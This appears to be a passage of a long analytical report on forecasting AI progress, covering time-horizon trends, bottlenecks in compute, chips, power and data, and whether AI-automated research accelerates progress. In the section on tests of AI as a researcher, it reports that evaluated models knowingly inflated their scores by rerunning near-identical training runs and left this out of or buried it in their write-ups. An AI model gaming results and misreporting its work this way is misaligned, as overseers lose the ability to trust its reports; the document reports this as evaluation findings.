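| Slower rival | Doubling every 7.2 months: 71 hours, then 127 |
| Rival that levels off | A logistic curve with a stated ceiling and early growth rate |
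| Which models count | The best public model on each date, whoever made it |
| Dividing line | 95 hours in June, 226 in December |
| If the tests run out | Postpone the verdict unless the lower bounds settle it |
| If the tasks change | Rerun older models on the new tasks and restate every value above |

The dividing lines are halfway between the two straight trends on a logarithmic scale. If the starting value is exact and one of these trends is correct, a single measurement with METR's usual error falls on the wrong side about 20% of the time in June and 5% in December. If the starting value is equally noisy, these figures rise to 28% and 12%, so June is too early to choose between the trends. The December test is stronger than the earlier table's general search for a slowdown because the forecaster has already named the rival trend and its start date. Choosing these after seeing the data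 removes that advantage, because with enough possible dates and slopes, some slowdown will nearly always seem to fit.

A logistic curve, the rival that levels off, reaches 117 hours in June and 296 in December if it starts at 40 hours with an early doubling time of 3.6 months and a ceiling of 1,000 hours. Both values are on the fast side of the dividing lines, so a result that rules out the slower trend would not rule out this S-curve, even though in December it would be only about five months from its inflection point.

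## Predicting a slowdown from its causes

A logistic curve can pass a held-out test until a few months before its inflection point, so earlier warning has to come from other evidence. One approach is to list what drives AI progress and estimate when each driver will slow. Progress depends on new techniques and on inputs such as chips, electricity and data, and either can run short while the other is plentiful.

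### Long trends made of short ones

Several S-curves in a row can look like one long climb. Astral Codex Ten gives the air speed record as an example and divides it into three or four generations of engine, each improving until it neared its limits. The table lists some of the official records.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
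| 1923 | Curtiss R2C | Propeller | 430 km/h | – |
| 1931 | Supermarine S.6B | Propeller | 656 km/h | 5.4% |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 km/h | 1.8% |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 km/h | 4.4% |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet with afterburner | 1,822 km/h | 5.8% |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet that works partly as a ramjet | 3,332 km/h | 6.9% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet that works partly as a ramjet | 3,530 km/h | 0.5% |

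A curve fitted to these records in 1939 would have shown a plateau. The plateau was real for piston-engined planes, none of which officially beat that year's record for three decades. But the first jet aircraft flew four months after the Messerschmitt set the record, and records were soon rising at their old pace again.

The plateau since 1976 has a different cause, because a faster technology already existed. The rocket-powered X-15 reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but it did not qualify for this record because a bomber carried it into the air. Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the climb partly to a lack of economic and political will, and a new technique extends a trend only if somebody will pay for it.

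Moore's law has lasted much longer. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years. Engineers kept the trend going with a series of inventions, including new insulating materials in 2007, fin-shaped transistors in 2011 and printing with extreme ultraviolet light in 2019.

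Processor clock speed doubled about twelve times between 1971 and 2004, when heat became a problem, and has not doubled since. Transistor counts kept rising, so someone who predicted in 2004 that chips were about to hit a limit would have been right only about clock speed.

### AI's techniques so far

From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, much of the progress came from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4's 2022 run at about 2 × 10^25 operations on 24,000 chips. It puts the runs of the leading 2024 models at perhaps 3 × 10^26 operations, fifteen times as many, on 100,000 newer chips.

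Reasoning models followed in September 2024, with gains from reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Agents became a major source of gains in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts four drivers because he separates reinforcement learning from computing power per answer. In March 2025 he predicted that all four would keep producing gains through 2028, and in October 2026 he found that they had so far.

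Progress from a technique can slow even while the technique still works. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, and the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% in one year and to 50% in the next. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 50-fold in the first year and 25-fold in the second. In the third year it can grow at most tenfold, and after that only as fast as total training compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecasts a slowdown based on this arithmetic.

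### When the next technique comes late

Suppose each technique eventually doubles the time horizon six times, and the number of doublings it has delivered by year t follows a logistic curve:

doublings = 6 · σ(2(t - m))

Here m is the year in which the technique has delivered half its gains. In the first scenario, m is 1 for the first technique, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and so on. In the second scenario, m is two years later for the third technique and all later ones.

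| Year | Every technique on time | Third technique two years late | Doublings gained that year if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 minute | 1 minute | – |
| 3 | 8 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.9 |
| 4 | 64 minutes | 39 minutes | 2.4 |
| 5 | 8.5 hours | 64 minutes | 0.7 |
| 6 | 68 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.7 |
| 7 | 546 hours | 9.2 hours | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4,369 hours | 69 hours | 2.9 |

If the techniques arrive on time, the horizon doubles three times a year, and a logarithmic chart shows a straight line in which the separate curves are not visible. If the third technique comes late, the horizon doubles only 1.4 times between years 4 and 6 instead of six times. The growth rate then recovers fully because the list of techniques is not fixed, unlike the list in Ge and colleagues' theorem. However, every later milestone comes two years late.

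The stall is also hard to see at first, because at year 4 the late scenario is behind by a factor of 1.6, which is within METR's usual measurement error. By year 5 the gap has grown to a factor of eight.

People disagree about whether new techniques will keep arriving on time. Those who expect them to can point out that each new AI technique so far took over while earlier ones were still producing gains. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers keep inventing ways to generate data when the supply seems to be running out, though it asks how long that can last. Developers also have far more money and staff to look for the next technique than they had in 2019.

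Sceptics can reply that this record covers only three or four techniques, which analysts identified after they had worked. Gaps between techniques can also be much longer than the average. If techniques arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance of waiting at least four years for the next one is e^(-2), or 14%. The chance of at least one such gap among the next three is 35%. The assumption of random arrival is probably too pessimistic if techniques come from steady research effort, since more effort would then shorten the gaps. It may be too optimistic if researchers found the easiest ideas first.

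### Compute for training

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Faster hardware and larger clusters increased the computing power available for these runs only about 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, so developers must also have used the hardware for longer or more efficiently.

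Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because at some point a developer does better to wait and train on newer chips with better algorithms. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and warns that growth could slow after 2027. Without that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, growth would fall from fivefold to 2.9-fold a year. If hardware were the only remaining source of growth, it would fall to 2.4-fold.

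Developers could compensate by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. The combined share of the five best-resourced developers was probably under half.

That leaves room for the five developers' share to roughly double. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the five developers' compute grew at those rates while world supply grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would double in one and a half to four years, between mid-2027 and late 2029. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as world supply.

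Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted an earlier slowdown, because investors prefer to see the returns on one round of spending before they pay for the next, and larger projects take longer to finish. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. The essay's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar stock of compute from around 2030 to around 2035.

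So far, spending has not followed that path. The essay started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, and the more recent figure is threefold. The essay also acknowledged that xAI had built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. But the prediction covered the next several years, so one fast year does not refute it.

### Chips

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

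These figures already imply a modest slowdown. Total capacity is roughly the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, capacity growth must slow toward that rate. The doubling time of capacity would lengthen from seven months to nine, even without a new shortage.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, as the main limit on chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. High-bandwidth memory became the main limit in 2025 and will probably remain so through 2027. Advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the calculations, comes next.

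Growth can continue through a bottleneck, but only as fast as suppliers can expand. The estimates that Epoch AI used put packaging capacity at the manufacturer TSMC at roughly 14,500 wafers (the silicon discs that carry chips) a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity therefore grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, while packaging was scarce or close to it. The time horizon grew faster in those years than before, so news of a chip shortage is poor evidence that AI progress is about to slow.

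Advanced logic may be a harder limit because phones and computers use it too. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. These designers can outbid other buyers for a while, but if their share of advanced logic doubled every year, it would reach 96% in 2028.

Beyond that, the limit could be the machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, places this limit between 2028 and 2030. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and, according to the notes, will make about 100 a year by 2030. The notes are second-hand, but their dates fit the estimate for logic chips.

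### Electricity, sites and local opposition

*Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that the US power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* lists shortages of gas turbines and transformers, along with slow grid connections and approvals. Financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, according to an August 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

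Forecasts of electricity use can be converted into growth in compute. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use by 2030, or about 25% growth a year over five years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year. At those rates, compute could grow by a factor of about 1.75 a year (1.25 × 1.4).

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, have a higher joint forecast. They expect AI power capacity in the United States to grow from about 5 gigawatts (GW) to more than 50 by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. That would allow compute to grow about 2.2-fold a year. Both rates are below the recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, so either chip efficiency will have to improve faster than before, compute growth will slow, or the forecasts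 are too low.

Individual data centers provide the most precisely dated warnings of a slowdown. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But no known project would clearly beat Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027. The trend implied a record of nearly 4 million H100 equivalents by the end of September 2027, while Colossus 2 was due to have about 1.1 million. Epoch AI expected two larger projects to bring the record back to trend around the start of 2028.

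The gap had partly closed by September 2026. In Epoch AI's newer data on electric power, Colossus 2 was due to grow from 946 megawatts (MW) to 1,531 MW in February 2027. This revision went against Epoch AI's expectation that delays to planned sites were more likely than early completions.

The power capacity of the largest AI data center still looks likely to grow more slowly over the longer term. The current record is about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the largest planned site would reach 2,263 MW in May 2028. That implies capacity doubling about every 17 months, compared with every ten months since mid-2024. Companies can get around the limit on a single site by spreading a training run over several, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes. If past trends continued, the leading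 AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW, about the output of nine nuclear reactors.

Local opposition to data centers could cause a slowdown that no growth curve accounts for. The IEA describes data centers as a highly visible flashpoint for concerns about energy prices and the environment. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) calls them a physical drag on the AI boom and shows a $16 billion site in Saline, Michigan. One refused permit for a site that size can delay a noticeable part of a developer's plans. Opposition may also increase as construction reaches more towns, which would make past growth a poor guide to its effect.

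### Data

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined data as one of four possible limits, alongside power, chips and the time signals take to travel through a training cluster. That year, Epoch AI also estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

*Slowdown After 2028* makes the most pessimistic of these forecasts, based on both new text running out and compute growing more slowly. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

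Text matters less than it did when pretraining was the main source of progress. A model trained by reinforcement learning produces its own attempts, so the developer needs tasks with checkable answers more than new text. A shortage of data would therefore probably show up first in skills that are hard to check, where METR's November results were already weaker.

### How much a compute slowdown would delay milestones

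Forecasters still need to convert slower compute growth into slower progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model for this. Becker works at METR. The model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply that compute, so A · C is effective compute. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent β sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps.

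By the second equation, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of E. The growth rate of the horizon is then:

growth of Y = γ · (growth of C + (λ/β) · growth of E)

Here γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. If γ is constant and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth also halves the horizon's growth.

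Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A shared slope explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. The line flattened a little for the largest models, which may be a sign of diminishing returns.

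For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week at 50% success | 2 years |
| One week at 50%, with diminishing returns | 7 years |
| One month at 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month at 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower rate. If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away at the old rate arrives two years late, and a milestone that was three years away arrives six years late.

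The forecast assumes that compute for experiments is the only input to better algorithms, so it excludes a future in which AI researchers speed up progress without more compute. When the three researchers added human staff to the model, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The table's dates are outdated because the paper extrapolated from the seven-month doubling time. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in December 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches one working month (167 hours) in about July 2027. That is before the projected slowdown begins, so the four-year delay would disappear. If the 80% horizon is eight hours at the same date, it would reach one month around April 2028, and most of the seven-year delay would disappear too. The slowdown would instead delay longer horizons.

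The faster growth also weakens the paper's premise that the horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates. The horizon began growing faster around 2024, but growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, and Epoch AI's estimate for training compute shows no matching speedup. New techniques probably account for much of the difference. If so, a well-timed technique could hide a slowdown in compute, and a gap between techniques could be mistaken for a compute slowdown.

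The formula is still useful for comparing causes. Suppose training compute and experiment compute both grow fivefold a year, and then training runs stop getting longer. Growth in training compute falls to between 2.4-fold and 2.9-fold a year, while experiment compute grows as before. With the paper's estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon's growth rate falls by 17% to 23%, and its doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to between 4.4 and 4.7 months. Such a change would be hard to detect within a year. A slowdown in the supply of chips or power would slow the horizon's growth more, because it would also affect experiments.

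### Combining the causes into a range of dates

A calculator on the website of a Stanford course sets the growth rate of AI compute to that of its slowest-growing input. This rule works when every input is fully in use, but it can mislead when one is not. The supply of advanced logic could grow slowly for years without limiting AI, because AI chips used only 12% of it in 2025. A forecaster would do better to estimate when demand for each input will reach supply, and use the earliest date among inputs that have no substitute.

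Most of the dates above fall between 2027 and 2030. Longer training runs may stop contributing to compute growth around 2027, and a rising share of world compute may stop contributing between 2027 and 2029. Logic chips and the machines that make them could become the limit between 2028 and 2030, with electricity a problem throughout. If new models appear six to twelve months after the compute that trains them, a slowdown from these causes would first affect the time horizon between late 2027 and 2031. The slowdown would be a downward trend break to slower exponential growth, because the supply of compute would keep growing under all of these limits. A gap between techniques could come at any time and could look more like a plateau.

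The chance of a slowdown also depends on whether its causes tend to occur together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that power limits will halve growth by the end of 2028, a 20% chance that chip limits will, and a 25% chance that a gap between techniques will. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 - 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 58%. If the other two happen only when power limits do, it is 30%. Power and chips both depend on the same investment plans, so the chance that at least one of those two halves growth should be lower than if they were independent.

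Each cause would show up somewhere else before it affected the time horizon.

| Cause | Likely first sign |
|---|---|
| Training runs stop getting longer | Developers release models after runs no longer than the previous generation's |
| Developers run out of spare chips to claim | The largest developers' compute grows no faster than world supply |
| Memory or logic runs short | Suppliers sell out further ahead, and quarterly chip sales grow less than 2.5-fold a year |
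| Power runs short | Finished buildings wait for grid connections, and more sites rely on their own gas plants |
| Local opposition | Permits fail or take longer, and completion dates slip in satellite and planning records |
| Text runs out | Larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains for the same increase in compute |
| The next technique is late | The horizon grows more slowly while compute keeps growing at its old rate |
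| Users compete with researchers for chips | Prices rise or developers ration use, and experiments get a smaller share of compute |

The last of these may have begun. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. High demand could leave less compute for research at first but more later, because it also gives developers revenue to buy more chips.

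## Whether AI research done by AI will bend the curve upward

Shortages of chips, power or new techniques would slow AI progress, but AI systems that do AI research could bend the curve upward, because each improvement would help produce the next. This feedback can cause lasting acceleration or a burst of progress that fades, and the two look alike at first.

### The feedback loop and its threshold

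Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

1. Better AI provides more research labor.
2. More labor increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. More effort produces better AI.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers a future in which AI does all AI research and the supply of computing power stays fixed. Progress then has to come from better software, such as training methods that get more ability out of the same chips. Its pace depends on r, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

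Each doubling of software performance lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

The table starts from a company whose software performance doubled once a year under human researchers. AI then takes over all the research, and the next doubling takes three months.

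| Doubling since automation | r = 2: months it takes | r = 2: total months | r = 0.5: months it takes | r = 0.5: total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 24 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 8.4 | 48 | 93 |

When r is 2, growth is hyperbolic. Infinitely many doublings fit into about ten months, so something outside the formula has to stop it.

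When r is 0.5, the company makes two years' worth of progress in the first nine months. The third doubling then takes a year, as it did before automation, and the fourth takes two. On a logarithmic chart, the line is shallow, then steep, then shallow again, which makes the speed-up an S-curve. It has no strict ceiling, because the doublings continue at longer and longer intervals.

If the company keeps adding chips, growth settles at a steady rate instead of fading:

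growth of software = r / (1 - r) · growth of compute

With r at 0.5, software would double as often as compute, or about every nine months if compute grows in line with recent chip sales.

Real automation is gradual, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart. While AI is still taking over more of the work, the pace can keep rising even if r is below 1. A company that speeds up for two years may be only partway through automating its research.

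Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Software probably improved faster, which implies r is above 1. But computing power for experiments also grew in those years, so some of the improvement they credit to researchers may have come from the extra experiments.

Fixed computing power weakens the second stage. Suppose that labor and experiments are equally important, so that effort is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and compute. Doubling labor alone then raises effort by only 41%, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. The first case in the table, where r is exactly 2, would become ordinary exponential growth with a doubling every three months. In general, the loop accelerates if the strengths of the three stages multiply to more than 1, where a stage's strength is the number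 of times its output doubles when its input doubles once.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, also held about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

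On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how much the answer depends on the analysis.

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
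| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed spread of task difficulty, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The team was not unanimous. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

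METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

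Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted information that it said could help other developers speed up, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. The redactions matter least for the estimate of the overall pace, which the AECI scores partly support, and most for the 80% figure, which has hardly any public evidence behind it.

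Anthropic's own view was close to METR's. In August, the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

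### A late arrival or a second break

Anthropic's speed-up may have a more ordinary cause than AI assistance. In a comment posted after METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break in the ECI came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024). Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's break, its close resemblance to OpenAI's would be a coincidence, because coding agents were too weak to have caused OpenAI's.

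On this account, Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and its faster pace is a one-time change. METR's finding on training compute does not rule this out, since a company can move compute into reinforcement learning without increasing the total. Anthropic's data on training compute in each area would help settle the question, but while METR had access to it, the public does not.

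The shape of the break is also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but the unreleased models in METR's data do not fit that pattern. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump with Mythos fits well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. Some lasting acceleration at Anthropic is therefore likely, but it may be well short of a doubling, and what caused it is less certain.

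### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works this out in three steps.

First, AI capabilities depend on both training compute and software, and only software progress has sped up. If each used to provide half of the growth, software has to improve three times as fast as before for overall growth to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If software used to provide two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times.

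Second, better software requires experiments as well as labor. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments has not sped up, labor has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labor.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so the speed-up in labor has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that it would need to reach about ten times after several months. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams lose time to coordination.

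The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for other estimates of the overall pace, assuming that software used to provide half of the growth and that AI caused all of the speed-up.

| Overall pace | Software progress | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
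| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Squaring the speed-up to estimate the labor required also assumes that labor accounts for half of research effort. If it accounted for two thirds, a threefold software speed-up would need about five times as much labor, not nine.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But those reports came from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Given a range of 2.6 to 25, the match adds little support.

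### The forecasts that moved to 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

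All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The table shows the arrival date for the superhuman researcher under each of their methods.

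| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending growth in the speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

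The five methods agree to within about eighteen months, but they share most of their inputs, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. Several rely on METR's estimate or on evidence from Anthropic's staff and internal data, so an error there would shift several dates together. The February date also comes from a small and unusual subset of the model's runs. The group found that the date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The group looked for the reason its model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

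Davidson sees METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Of the three stages, he now considers the first much stronger than before, the second stronger and the third slightly stronger. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster than it would otherwise be.

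### Tests of AI as a researcher

Direct tests of AI research have produced much weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round of an Epoch AI evaluation in which AI agents try to invent a new training method. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

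Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training and seemed to copy earlier work. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for the slower training and removed improvements outside the task's scope.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People would have to check all such work carefully, which would use up part of the time AI saves.

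Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial, uncredited copy of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble implementing a known idea as well as inventing a new one.

The test used a single target, a published success. Nobody knows how many human teams would find something as good with 3,000 GPU-hours, since failed attempts are rarely published. The test also measured full autonomy, whereas Anthropic's speed-up comes mainly from people working with AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". The two results are compatible and suggest that AI is a powerful assistant but still a poor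 independent researcher.

### Tasks, progress and experiments

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating research tasks does not automate research progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter he writes with Sayash Kapoor, makes part of the case. Most evaluations of AI agents as researchers use narrow tasks with easily checked results, but much real research is neither narrow nor easy to check. Early evidence from two case studies in the article suggests that agents cannot yet do this open-ended research.

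The tasks that AI cannot do could limit progress. If AI makes 90% of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged, the whole job takes 19% as long as before, a speed-up of 5.3 times. Even if that 90% took no time, the whole job would be only ten times faster. Cotra's tenfold estimate therefore requires AI to speed up nearly everything researchers do, including deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean.

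Researchers can get around part of this limit by changing how they work. When an experiment takes minutes to set up, they can try twenty ideas instead of thinking for a week about which one to try. But this replaces judgment with computing power, which is scarce.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, sees signs of such a bottleneck in OpenAI's November report on its research. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had also risen, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Grendel1209 concludes that the report is evidence against METR's estimate, since a company with models almost as good should see a similar speed-up. The flat experiment count is what one would expect if chips rather than labor limited research, but progress may still be speeding up if researchers are choosing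 better experiments or running larger ones.

Davidson replies that the strictest version of the bottleneck argument has already failed. It predicts that extra labor makes little difference unless compute for experiments also grows faster, yet Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. This reply depends on METR's estimate that AI caused most of the doubling. Davidson also accepts that a bottleneck may appear later, or that some algorithms may work only in larger training runs, which better software alone cannot provide. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

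Eth and Davidson discuss another possible limit, the length of training runs. If every doubling of software performance needed a new three-month run, the accelerating case in the first table would stay at one doubling every three months. They answer that better algorithms also shorten experiments and training runs, so this limit could loosen as progress continues.

### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

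Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he argues that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons are that ideas get harder to find, each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and developers may need better AI just to keep up the current pace. He also cites his finding that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks.

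If the threshold is 1, Naam's estimate puts the strength of the loop between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, an improvement of one doubling from another source, such as more chips, would lead to another 0.2 doublings through the loop, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. In the long run, feedback would therefore add only 11% to 25% to progress from other sources.

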